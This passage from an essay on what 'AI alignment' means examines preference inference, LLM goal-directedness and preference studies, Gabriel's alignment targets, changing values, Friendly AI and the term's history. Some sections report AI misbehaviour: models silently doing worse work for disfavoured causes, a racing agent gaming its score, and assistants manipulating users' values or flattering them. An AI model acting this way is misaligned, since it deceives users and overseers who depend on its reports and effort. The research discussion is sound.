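An observer cannot infer what a system wants from any amount of its behaviour without assuming something about how it chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how an AI might infer what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores how good each action is for the agent, and a "planner", which contains all of the agent's rationality and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour.

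Suppose H wants apples, and an assistant who could buy apples or oranges buys apples. Let $R$ be a reward function that gives 1 for the fruit H wants and 0 for the other. At least three kinds of assistant would make this choice:

| Assistant | Reward for apples | Reward for oranges | How it chooses | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward $R$ | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Apples |
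| Perfectly anti-rational, with reward $-R$ | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Apples |
| No preference, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Buys apples regardless | Apples |

All three assistants bring home the same bag of apples, but Christiano's definition classifies them differently. The rational assistant is trying to please H and is therefore aligned. The anti-rational assistant wants to disappoint H, but always picks the action that is worst for its own purposes. The assistant with a habit isn't trying to do anything.

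Watching the assistant for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. If H wants a different fruit each day and the assistant always gets it right, the rational and anti-rational explanations still fit, and so does habit, if the habit is "buy whatever H wants today". Experiments don't help either, because reversing both the goal and the way of choosing leaves behavior unchanged in every situation, including the ones Ward and colleagues set up. Their proof avoids this problem by assuming the agent is optimal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same symmetry, since it scores the cheese-avoiding mouse as high as the cheese-seeking one.

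A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the anti-rational assistant, however absurd it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. The habit explanation is close to the simplest possible, since it only has to record the behaviour. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it must specify exactly how the agent falls short of perfect rationality. They argue for this last point but do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

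People can read each other's intentions, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions".

### Does assuming rationality make the definition circular?

If we can identify a system's goal only by assuming that it is fairly rational, Christiano's definition is underspecified until we add that assumption, but it isn't circular. We call behaviour rational when it serves the agent's goal, and we work out the goal by asking what the behaviour would rationally serve. This is like having one equation with two unknowns. If $x + y = 10$, we can't find $x$ until someone tells us $y$. The definition also passes the test of eliminability, because we can state the assumption that a system usually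 picks actions that serve its goals without using "aligned" or any synonym.

Judging what a system is trying to do becomes circular if we assume that it means well. Suppose a company explains each bad result as an honest mistake because its model is aligned, and then says the model must be aligned because it has only made honest mistakes. Christiano's definition makes this easy because it doesn't count honest mistakes as misalignment. An evaluator can nearly always attribute a failure either to good motives and poor competence or to bad motives and good competence, unless there is other evidence, such as a note in which the system writes that it is exceeding its instructions. Dai and Shah's argument about the careless imitation and its oracle was partly about which of these explanations to choose.

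The best protection is to measure competence separately. If a model says it didn't know H would mind, we can ask it in another conversation whether H would mind. A correct answer makes the excuse less believable, but the model may still have failed to think of it at the time.

### Looking for a goal inside the system

A habit and a plan can produce the same behaviour, but they should look different inside a machine. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to move around a grid with walls to reach a goal square. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got roughly 70% to 75% of the squares right and usually placed the goal within a couple of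 squares of its true position.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available according to its reconstructed map. When the model made a wrong move on the real grid, the move was right according to the map 57.9% of the time. This is some evidence that many of its failures were honest mistakes, like buying apples for someone without knowing they prefer oranges. The evidence is not very strong, because with only four possible moves, some of these matches would happen by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid more often than they matched the map, at about 87% when averaged over grid sizes. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its behaviour changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they don't claim to have shown that the map causes the moves.

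In another version of the task, the grid contained a key that was useless because there was no door. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It is hard to say whether the model was trying to get the key or only had a habit of moving towards keys.

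Even a perfect map would not show what the model wants, because an agent that wanted to avoid the goal square would also need to know where it was. To distinguish that agent from one that wants to reach the square, researchers would have to find whatever ranks the possible outcomes and work out which end of the ranking the system steers towards. One way to test whether anyone can do this is to plant a hidden goal in a model and then look for it. Rajcic and Søgaard add that their question about cheese still applies when researchers look inside a model, because they have to decide in advance how finely to describe the goals they are looking for.

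### Effort and preferences in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something close to what Christiano means by trying. They ask how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

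Suppose a model has to build a tall tower out of blocks. In this made-up example, random choices would give a 15 cm tower, and full use of the model's abilities would give an 18 cm one. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3. A clumsy model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, just as the clumsy gardener counts as aligned.

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. For example, the models could measure a block repeatedly to get a better estimate of its height, but all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway.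 Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only partly. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

In a sense, the spring 2025 models were trying to do what the prompt asked, but not as hard as they could. The method has to assume that a model does its best on the small tasks that reveal its abilities, so it partly assumes the effort it is meant to measure. It also ignores any goals beyond the one in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might be lazy, or it might be trying to keep its answers short because its training rewarded that.

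Other researchers ask models to choose between outcomes, looking for goals that nobody put in the prompt. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) asked seven models which of two policies they preferred, or whether they would rather save people of one nationality or another. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, after being promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. Work for an outcome the model ranked high beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because the work they produced when urged to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

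A consistent ranking in a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model is trying to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. This is partly good for alignment, since a user doesn't want a worse translation because the model dislikes the sponsor. But the work did get worse when Zhou and Ackerman attached it to causes that most people would call harmful. It won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models seem to have held back on the work H had asked for without saying so.

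The rankings may also be less consistent than they look. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied an outcome step by step and found that models' preferences followed the expected general trend in 77.2% of tests, but that on average only 59.5% kept strictly to the right order. More capable models tend to be more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 on one dataset between capability and the chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Part of the effect came from weaker models that favoured options in a particular position.

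Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that some of these inconsistencies come from a model having several rankings. They asked seven models to compare jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every case, they could rule out a single ranking with random noise as the explanation. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

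Chawla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models reflect plural preferences, but some of the rankings may reflect different errors instead. In their data, it took the equivalent of almost five rankings to explain one small model's (OLMo 3 7B) answers about which city was larger, which is a question of fact, not preference. If some of the rankings do reflect different aims, a user who asks the same question twice may get answers that serve different aims. The model could then be trying to do what H wants in one answer but not in the next, and it would make more sense to call the individual answers aligned than the model.

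## Which of a person's wants the definition means

What a person wants is no clearer than what a model wants. Christiano included clarifying "what H wants" in the alignment problem, and wrote that we won't be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants until we are clearer about what that means.

The definition isn't circular, even though applying it seems to require solving part of the problem of building an aligned system. People wanted things long before anyone built an AI, and other people managed to find out what those things were. We can explain wanting without using "aligned" or a synonym, so the definition passes the test of eliminability. However, it is underspecified, because people want things in several senses and Christiano didn't choose one.

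Some ways of specifying "what H wants" would make the definition circular. If it meant what H would want after years of reflection with an aligned AI as adviser, nobody could apply the definition without already knowing which AIs are aligned.

Letting H choose which sense of "want" to use does not always settle the question, because H's choice is also something H wants in one sense or another. If H says "go by what I mean, not what I say", means it, and would stand by it if better informed, we get the same answer whichever sense we start with. But if a smoker says "hide my cigarettes" and then hunts through the cupboards for them, the smoker's words and behaviour give different answers, so the result depends on which we consult first.

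### Six alarms for one request

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A made-up example shows how these can differ. At midnight, Nina tells her assistant, "Wake me at six so I can catch the early train." She doesn't know that the train leaves at 5:50. While she sleeps, the meeting she is travelling to moves online. She has also forgotten that she promised her neighbour a lift to hospital, though she would break the promise even if reminded.

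| Target | What the assistant goes by | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her words | 6:00 |
| Expressed intentions | She means to catch the early train | 5:15 |
| Revealed preferences | She has switched off her last twenty early alarms and taken the eight o'clock train | 7:15 |
| Informed preferences | If she knew about the meeting, she would sleep in and join online at nine | 8:30 |
| Interests | She has slept four hours a night all week and would be better off missing the meeting | None |
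| Values | She ought to drive her neighbour at seven | 6:30 |

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, finds problems with each of the first five. It is hard to put everything we care about into an instruction or a score. An AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide, but people can intend foolish or cruel things. A system that works faster than anyone can direct it will also meet situations its user has no intentions about.

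People's behaviour is weak evidence of what they want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, and they have preferences about how others should live. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have always had little may learn not to hope for more. An AI that inferred their wants from their choices would therefore keep giving them little.

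Informed preferences correct mistakes of fact but not bad aims, so an AI that followed Nina's could still harm her neighbour. Some philosophers reply that a fully rational person would not choose a worthless aim, such as counting blades of grass at the expense of health and friendships, but they disagree about which aims are worthwhile. People agree more about interests, since most accept that health, security and company are good for a person. But theft can also be in someone's interest. Gabriel therefore prefers the sixth target, under which an AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. This can still leave people much control, as in John Stuart Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else.

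Christiano could mean only the first four targets, because people can want things that are bad for them or wrong. An assistant that let Nina sleep for her health would be looking after her, but not trying to do what she wants.

Reading the definition de dicto doesn't help us choose among the four, because that reading only excuses mistakes of fact. Two assistants could know every fact about Nina and still set different alarms, because one follows her stated purpose and the other follows her habits. Each could fairly claim to be trying to do what she wants.

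A person's intention can often be brought in line with their informed preference if the assistant can talk to them. If the meeting had moved at eleven in the evening, the assistant could have told Nina, and she would have formed a new intention that matched her informed preference. The choice of target matters most when asking is impossible or too burdensome, and here the assistant would have to wake Nina to ask her.

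### The case against preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even when we know them. A preference only ranks one option above another. We may know that Nina prefers the train to driving, but we can't tell what she would think of a cheap coach unless we know whether she cares about cost, comfort or the climate. People construct their preferences from reasons and values like these, so an AI that learns only the rankings will often guess wrongly what they want in new situations.

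Sometimes there is no ranking to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, yet may not find them equally good. We can test for this by adding a small bonus to one side. If the options were exactly equal, an extra £100 for staying would settle the matter:

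$$u(\text{stay}) = u(\text{go}) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{stay with £100 more}) > u(\text{go}).$$

A single scale of value, $u$, can't describe the preferences of someone who is still torn after the offer of £100. A system built to maximise such a scale would pick a country for them anyway.

Preferences also vary with context, change over time and depend on what other people think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI should meet the standards of its role. By those standards, a good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone values, leaves hard choices to that person, and lets the person's values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to help that person hurt others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train models this way, even if they describe it differently. People who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge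 which one is more helpful or truthful, rather than which one they personally like.

The best defence of Christiano's definition is that it doesn't mention rankings or maximising. People who are torn about emigrating still want something from an assistant, perhaps facts about both countries and no pressure, and an assistant can try to provide that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that preferences are an adequate target for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, and that even a good assistant has to learn each user's preferences. So "good assistant" can't replace "what H wants", since nobody can be a good assistant to H without some idea of what H wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected should agree on the standard for a good assistant, which would also give the term a meaning that doesn't depend on "aligned".

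The critique succeeds against anyone who takes "what H wants" to mean a complete ranking for an AI to maximise. There is also a real disagreement about the burglar's assistant. Christiano's definition counts it as aligned with the burglar, but it fails the standards of its role.

### Wants that the system can change

Dai worried that well-meant help might corrupt people's values. That possibility is also a problem for the definition, because if H's later approval counts as what H wants, an AI can satisfy the definition by changing H's values.

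Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and learns that easing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

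In another example, they attach scores to the change. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see, and he gives the first exposure a score of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores the same material at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals for three days are:

| Whose scores count | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
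|---|---|---|
| Bob's before the change | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob's after the change | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 |

If we count Bob's scores on each day, the total after $n$ days is $-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$, so converting him is worthwhile from the third day. If only his final view counts, converting him is worthwhile from the first day. Carroll and colleagues think existing systems come close to both cases. Recommender systems trained on clicks respond to what users want at each moment, while chatbots trained on ratings respond to what people think after reading an answer, so their training can reward flattery.

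One remedy is to define alignment by what Bob wanted at the start. This protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, then by this definition the AI should keep him one, and should even win him back if he changes his mind by himself. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows a different problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though it made him miserable.

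Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment for cases like these and find a flaw in each. One uses the wants a person would have developed without the AI, but this rules out AI tutors and therapists that improve people's judgement. Another uses a single set of wants declared correct, as proposals based on idealised wants do, but someone has to decide which set is correct. The most cautious allows only actions that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

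They also point out that the same scores can fit a case where the influence seems good. If the conspiracy theories were piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, many parents would accept the −100. We can't tell from the numbers whether a change in someone's wants is legitimate, so the definition needs a separate account of legitimacy.

One possible account relies on H's current preferences about how those preferences should change. Most people don't want to be manipulated, and an AI trying to do what they want would respect that. In the thread under Christiano's post, Dai objected to framing the problem in terms of such preferences. Mathematicians, for example, want their beliefs to end up true as well as to change in ways they approve of. Similarly, if people can be wrong about what is valuable, following their present wishes about how to change may still lead them to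 value the wrong things.

The problem also arises across a whole society. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. A system that caused this shift could then look perfectly aligned by the new standards.

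### Intentions rebuilt afterwards

Even if H's wants stay the same, people can change their account of what H wanted. Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly. "Intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the person expected, or a result the person would have endorsed. After something goes wrong, people can easily pick whichever meaning makes the result "unintended". Almost any harm then counts as misalignment, so calling a harm misalignment doesn't help explain it.

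His example is an AI that invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. This AI might reasonably count as aligned if judged by what people knew and intended at the time. But if Transformers later contribute to severe harm, someone judging by consequences could call the same AI misaligned, even though it has not changed. It is also unclear how long to wait before judging, since a disaster in one decade might lead to something good in the next.

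Christiano's definition handles this example well because it depends on what the AI was trying to do when it made the invention. But someone still has to establish what H wanted, and that account can be reconstructed afterwards too. The reconstruction can also favour the system, if a company describes a user's request so broadly that it includes whatever the model did.

Großmann's remedy is to judge a system by intentions or other targets fixed in advance. He compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time. In another of his examples, an AI helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, and a pathogen later emerges that relies on a similar one. He takes this to show that alignment depends on facts that may not exist yet. By his own remedy, though, the help was aligned when the AI gave it, and only help given after people learn of the pathogen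 needs a new judgment.

The remedy works well for narrow tasks. If an agent may use only ten approved commands, anyone can check its log against the list. Open-ended requests are harder. Suppose H asks an assistant to organise a party for her father's eightieth birthday. It invites his brother, whom he hasn't spoken to in thirty years, and the party ends in a fight. H hadn't thought about the brother at all, so she had no earlier intention about him to consult. Such gaps are normal. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that intentions typically belong to partial plans that people fill in later.

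When H left something open, it seems better to ask what H would have said if someone had raised the question beforehand, given what was known then. If we treated everything H left open as permitted, the assistant could hire a brass band for £9,000, while treating it all as forbidden would mean it has to ask about the napkins. H's answer is still a reconstruction, but hindsight will distort it less if the evaluators rely on H's earlier messages and don't know how the party ended. Courts do much the same in negligence cases, where they ask what a reasonable person would have done and don't need a rule that the defendant wrote down in advance.

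For open-ended requests, the remedy therefore works only in a weaker form, in which we settle in advance what counts as evidence of H's intention, but not the whole intention. Sometimes even this gives no answer, because H would have had no opinion about the brother. Then we can only ask whether the assistant should have realised that the invitation was delicate and checked with her.

### Undefined values and fair procedures

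Replacing "wants" with "values" in the definition leaves another term undefined. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They decided to check whether each paper defined the term only after a first reading, because so few did. Their sample may exaggerate the reliance on preferences, since they drew it from papers citing four influential works, at least three of which are about training models on human feedback. But the papers could still be expected to define values, because the review included only those in which values were a central concern.

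Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that the right target for alignment is whatever principles a fair process produces, so people don't have to agree on values first. They consider human intentions an incomplete target, because intentions don't give enough guidance to a system that deals with many parties in many settings. They also think intentions provide the wrong kind of justification, since a user's intentions may not justify the system's actions to other people it affects, who may hold different values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar view, and adds that society should actively endorse the principles, which may vary with local customs and with the activity.

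One such process uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies this to AI, as Gabriel had proposed. People choosing a rule for assistants behind the veil wouldn't know whether they were Nina or her neighbour, so they couldn't favour themselves. They would also choose general principles, which the public can examine more easily than a large dataset of individual choices.

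Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right, but the move may still be worth making. People who disagree about taxes often agree about how to count votes, and the losing side usually accepts the result. The definition doesn't become circular either, because we can explain "fair" without using "aligned", such as by specifying who gets a hearing and who can appeal. Who should get a say is a further, difficult question.

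A fair process may still leave open what a particular person wants. Behind the veil, people might agree that assistants should do what their users want unless this would leave someone else stranded. That would settle the neighbour's claim to a lift. But when Nina has promised nobody anything, her assistant would still have to choose between 5:15, for the train she meant to catch, and 7:15, for the one she always takes. The agreement would settle that choice only if it also covered which of her wants should count.

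## Alignment as a relation between AI and humans: friendliness and later versions

Christiano's definition mentions only a system and its principal, so it covers the burglar's victim and Nina's neighbour only if the principal cares about them. An older definition, from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, concerns humans in general. Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He meant this standard to apply to every AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including any that become far more intelligent than people.

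### Twenty futurists

Yudkowsky used "friendliness" to refer to "external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly.'" He wrote that the term did not imply any particular inner design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. An AI that helped people out of habit could therefore be as friendly as one that cared about them.

Yudkowsky admitted that this leaves a lot open. If you ask twenty futurists which behaviours are friendly, he wrote, you will get twenty answers, because each imagines a different AI in a different future. They would agree that Skynet, the machine that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, is unfriendly. They would also call most killings unfriendly, but Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. He asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has knowingly asked for one.

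Yudkowsky reduced the disagreement by making the friendly action depend on the AI's job and on the facts. An AI that runs a city's traffic should do what is friendly for a traffic controller, and one that manages all the matter in a solar system should do what is friendly in that role. To show how facts matter, he imagined a planet where the Dexters, who want everyone to drive on the right, fight the Sinisters, who want everyone to drive on the left. Both want fewer accidents because they value human life, but they disagree about which side is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side actually has fewer accidents.

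The example works because the two factions ultimately want the same thing. If the Dexters thought driving on the right was sacred, accident statistics wouldn't settle the dispute. Yudkowsky knew the example was unusual. He couldn't think of a real issue that people had argued entirely on such practical grounds, and he expected the planet's inhabitants would also call their dispute a moral question.

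### When every programmer is wrong

Yudkowsky described a perfect Friendly AI as one that does the friendly thing even if one programmer is wrong about what that is, and a "truly perfect" one as one that does it even if all the programmers are wrong. If a later researcher wrote a better book, *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a completely different philosophy, a truly perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself to match. Yudkowsky presented this as an ideal, before considering what compromises a real design might need.

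An AI can do this only if it has some standard besides what its programmers told it. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI treat its programmers' mistakes the way people treat typing errors. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" deletes the q because it was never part of the plan. The AI would likewise treat bad code or a programmer's false belief as an error that made the result differ from what the programmers intended. If it had no other guidance, it would make the decision its programmers would make, or the one that a "normative" human (roughly, one who reasons without error) would ask for.

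Correcting programmers' mistakes doesn't help if their aims are bad. Yudkowsky therefore wanted friendliness to be based on what humans have in common, regardless of who wrote the code.

### "The Actual Definition of Friendliness"

Yudkowsky divides each person into three layers. The bottom layer is "panhuman", the complex mental equipment shared by at least 99% of people without neurological disorders. The middle layer consists of quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as abilities and the strength of an emotion. The top layer is personality, including beliefs and memories. The AI chooses between moral beliefs using a set of principles that Yudkowsky calls its "shaper network". These principles should ultimately rest on the two lower layers and take nothing from the programmer's personality.

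He proposed deriving one standard from many people by overlaying their preferences. Each preference is like a cloud over the possible outcomes, densest where an outcome satisfies it best. If people want similar things, the combined cloud has a clear centre, and the outcomes there count as grounded in humanity. Selfish preferences mostly cancel out because each person favours someone different, while altruistic preferences reinforce each other.

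Simple arithmetic shows why selfishness might cancel out. Suppose each of $n$ people gives a share $s$ of their concern to themselves and divides the rest equally among the others. The total concern for any one person is

$$s + (n-1)\cdot\frac{1-s}{n-1} = 1,$$

which is the same for everyone, however selfish people are. But this works only for biases that point in different directions. If most people care too little about foreigners or animals, adding up their preferences will preserve that bias just as it preserves altruism. Yudkowsky's AI could correct it only if principles drawn from the same humans condemned it.

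Yudkowsky let a majority settle basic questions of fairness. If 95% of humanity thinks that two children should split a candy bar equally, and each of the other 5% thinks it would be fairer to get the whole solar system, the 5% do not change the result. He also didn't require a unique answer to every question. The result had to be definite enough to exclude what nearly everyone rejects, such as exterminating humanity to solve a mathematical problem. It had to be at least as good as anything that a living human, or a human mind copied into a computer and improved, would devise. Any choices left open had to matter very little to each person compared with what everyone gained.

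This proposal is partly circular. The AI uses its principles to decide which human abilities are good, and uses human nature to correct its principles. Yudkowsky accepted that the parts of a system could depend on each other, but not that an arbitrary principle could justify itself. As a starting point, he proposed that a majority of "normative humanity" could decide anything in the personality layer that turned out to matter, or a majority of humanity if the decision had to come before anyone knew what "normative" meant. This plays the same role as the rule $m^0 = 1$ in the definition of powers, except that nothing guarantees that different starting points lead to the same result.

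Yudkowsky called the reasoning behind this very tentative. It also describes how an AI might work out which actions are friendly more than it specifies those actions. In 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a new account of what friendliness should aim at.

### Friendly like red is red

The shorter formula, that friendly behaviour is what humans would call friendly, looks circular because it uses "friendly" to define "friendly". Definitions of colour often look circular in the same way. On one view, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, because whether something falls under them depends on how certain observers would respond to it.

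The definition of red can still be informative, because we can recognise the response without already knowing which things are red. We can show people an object and see whether they sort it with ripe tomatoes or with limes. Similarly, we can describe an AI's conduct to people and see whether they welcome it, object to it or want to switch the machine off. We can describe these responses without the words "friendly" or "aligned", so a definition based on the responses can pass the test of eliminability.

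It passes only if we can also say which observers count, and under what conditions, without using those words. This is fairly easy for colour. Normal observers can be the people who tell the most samples apart, and normal light can be daylight at noon. If we defined normal observers as the ones who see red things as red, the definition would be circular again.

Yudkowsky's phrase "a human" leaves open whether the judge is the user, the programmers or a majority of everyone alive. Restricting the judges to people with good values would be circular if "good values" only means approving of friendly AIs. The judges also need time to think, and they need to know what the AI did and what resulted, including effects that appear only years later. A more recent definition by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has the same gap. He calls an AI "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that "we" would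 judge to be bad or dangerous. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out that this doesn't specify who "we" are or how many of us have to agree.

The judges must also be free of the AI's influence. Colour doesn't need this condition, because a tomato can't change the eyesight of the people looking at it, but an AI could make its conduct "friendly" by persuading everyone to like it. We can try to prevent this by using people's current values as the standard. Similarly, if everyone took a drug that made tomatoes look grey, we could still call tomatoes red, meaning that they look red to people as they are now. But this standard would also preserve people's current mistakes, as it would with Bob if he started out as a conspiracy theorist.

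The comparison also helps explain how every programmer could be wrong. Everyone in a room with yellow lamps may misjudge the colour of a shirt, and all the programmers may likewise misjudge an action in poor conditions. But if friendliness is defined as whatever the right judges would approve of in the right conditions, those judges can't be wrong about it then. Anyone who thinks a fully informed humanity could still approve of something harmful has to reject the definition.

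That person can instead treat human judgment as evidence of friendliness. Arbital describes a related problem, which it calls "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". Someone teaching an AI the concept "glove" wants it to attend to gloves, not to the user's decision to label something a glove or to whatever presses the labelling button. If friendliness works the same way, human approval is only the finger, and it points at benefit without harm. This removes the circularity but requires an explanation of benefit and harm, which the 2001 definition doesn't give.

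### Why MIRI gave up the word

In late 2014, MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" because it wanted a more neutral term for the same subject. Bensinger has since explained that Friendly AI research was always supposed to include the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe and possible to direct. But the word "friendly", like "value", suggested that a machine needed only the right values.

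Arbital's page on AI alignment defines the topic by good real-world outcomes and lists "Friendly AI" as another name for the same problem. It compares alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction, and warns that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way. It also objects that "AI safety" makes the work sound like an optional extra, when nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. The page uses Russell's term "value alignment problem" only for the part of the problem that involves matching an AI's preferences to those of humans.

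In a comment quoted in the forum thread *Don't call it AI alignment*, Bensinger still calls "AI alignment" a good name for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, but an imperfect one because Russell and later Christiano wanted "alignment" to mean something else. MIRI, Bensinger says, failed to coordinate with Russell to prevent the clash. Bensinger has given up on getting everyone to use the word the same way, and suggests saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters.

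A system is outcome-aligned if it acts in ways that are good for humans, or at least not bad, whatever its motives. This definition needs to exclude systems that do good only by luck. In 2010, people drafting an online definition of Friendly AI argued about a machine that tosses a coin, then destroys humanity if the coin lands heads or solves an open problem in mathematics if it lands tails. If the coin lands tails, the machine has done only good. One of them answered that we should judge a system by what we could expect of it beforehand, and by that standard the machine is terrible. This amendment is sensible, but it requires an evaluator to know how a system would behave in cases that never arise, which is hard to learn from its record alone.

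### Which meaning came first

Dai argues that "AI alignment" had a broad meaning before Christiano narrowed it, and that people should return to the original meaning or use a different term. Dai's main evidence is the Arbital page. Dai also cites a document Christiano had written by 2017, in which Christiano explained "AI alignment" as building systems that "robustly advance human interests".

Christiano at first thought his usage predated the Arbital page, which had no date and which the Internet Archive first saved in late 2017. When he learned that the page was older, he agreed that it was evidence of an earlier broad use, but he denied that the term had clearly had a broad meaning. MIRI's 2014 agenda defined alignment by the goals a system pursues, and in a 2016 talk Yudkowsky introduced the subject with a robot whose utility function was misaligned with ours. Christiano also recalled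 that Bensinger had suggested the word to him as a replacement for "AI control", which was already a narrow term. He added that virtually every problem people discussed as alignment was also a problem of intent.

The dates favour Dai, though less decisively than they seem to. According to a copy of the Arbital page, it was created on 26 March 2015 and last updated on 27 January 2017. Dai could vouch for the broad wording only as of January 2017, but even that date is before Christiano's 2018 post, and earlier drafts also defined the topic by good real-world outcomes. Christiano has a good case about what researchers were working on. The people who first used the word "alignment" may not have noticed the difference between the two definitions, because they expected a superintelligent AI with bad goals to produce bad outcomes.

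A later definition can be more useful than an earlier one, so being first is only a weak argument for either side's definition. One critic of the broad usage argued that "aligned" naturally means having good intentions, and that it would be strange to apply the word to an AI that might crave murdering everyone but couldn't get away with it. Bensinger replied that many political alliances are like that. When people say that Russia and China are aligned, they don't mean that either cares about the other as much as about itself. Bensinger also argued that researchers need a word about outcomes because they should focus on the results they want, and good intentions are only a loose proxy for those results.

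Some people favour the narrow usage for nearly the opposite reason. If "alignment" names the whole effort to survive advanced AI, people may assume that a system with good intentions is enough, when it might not be. Giving everyone a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still end in disaster if some people wanted disastrous things. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* combines the two meanings, requiring both good motives and good results. According to this post, people invented the term for the problem of making an AI so well aligned with your preferences or intentions that you can safely delegate to it.

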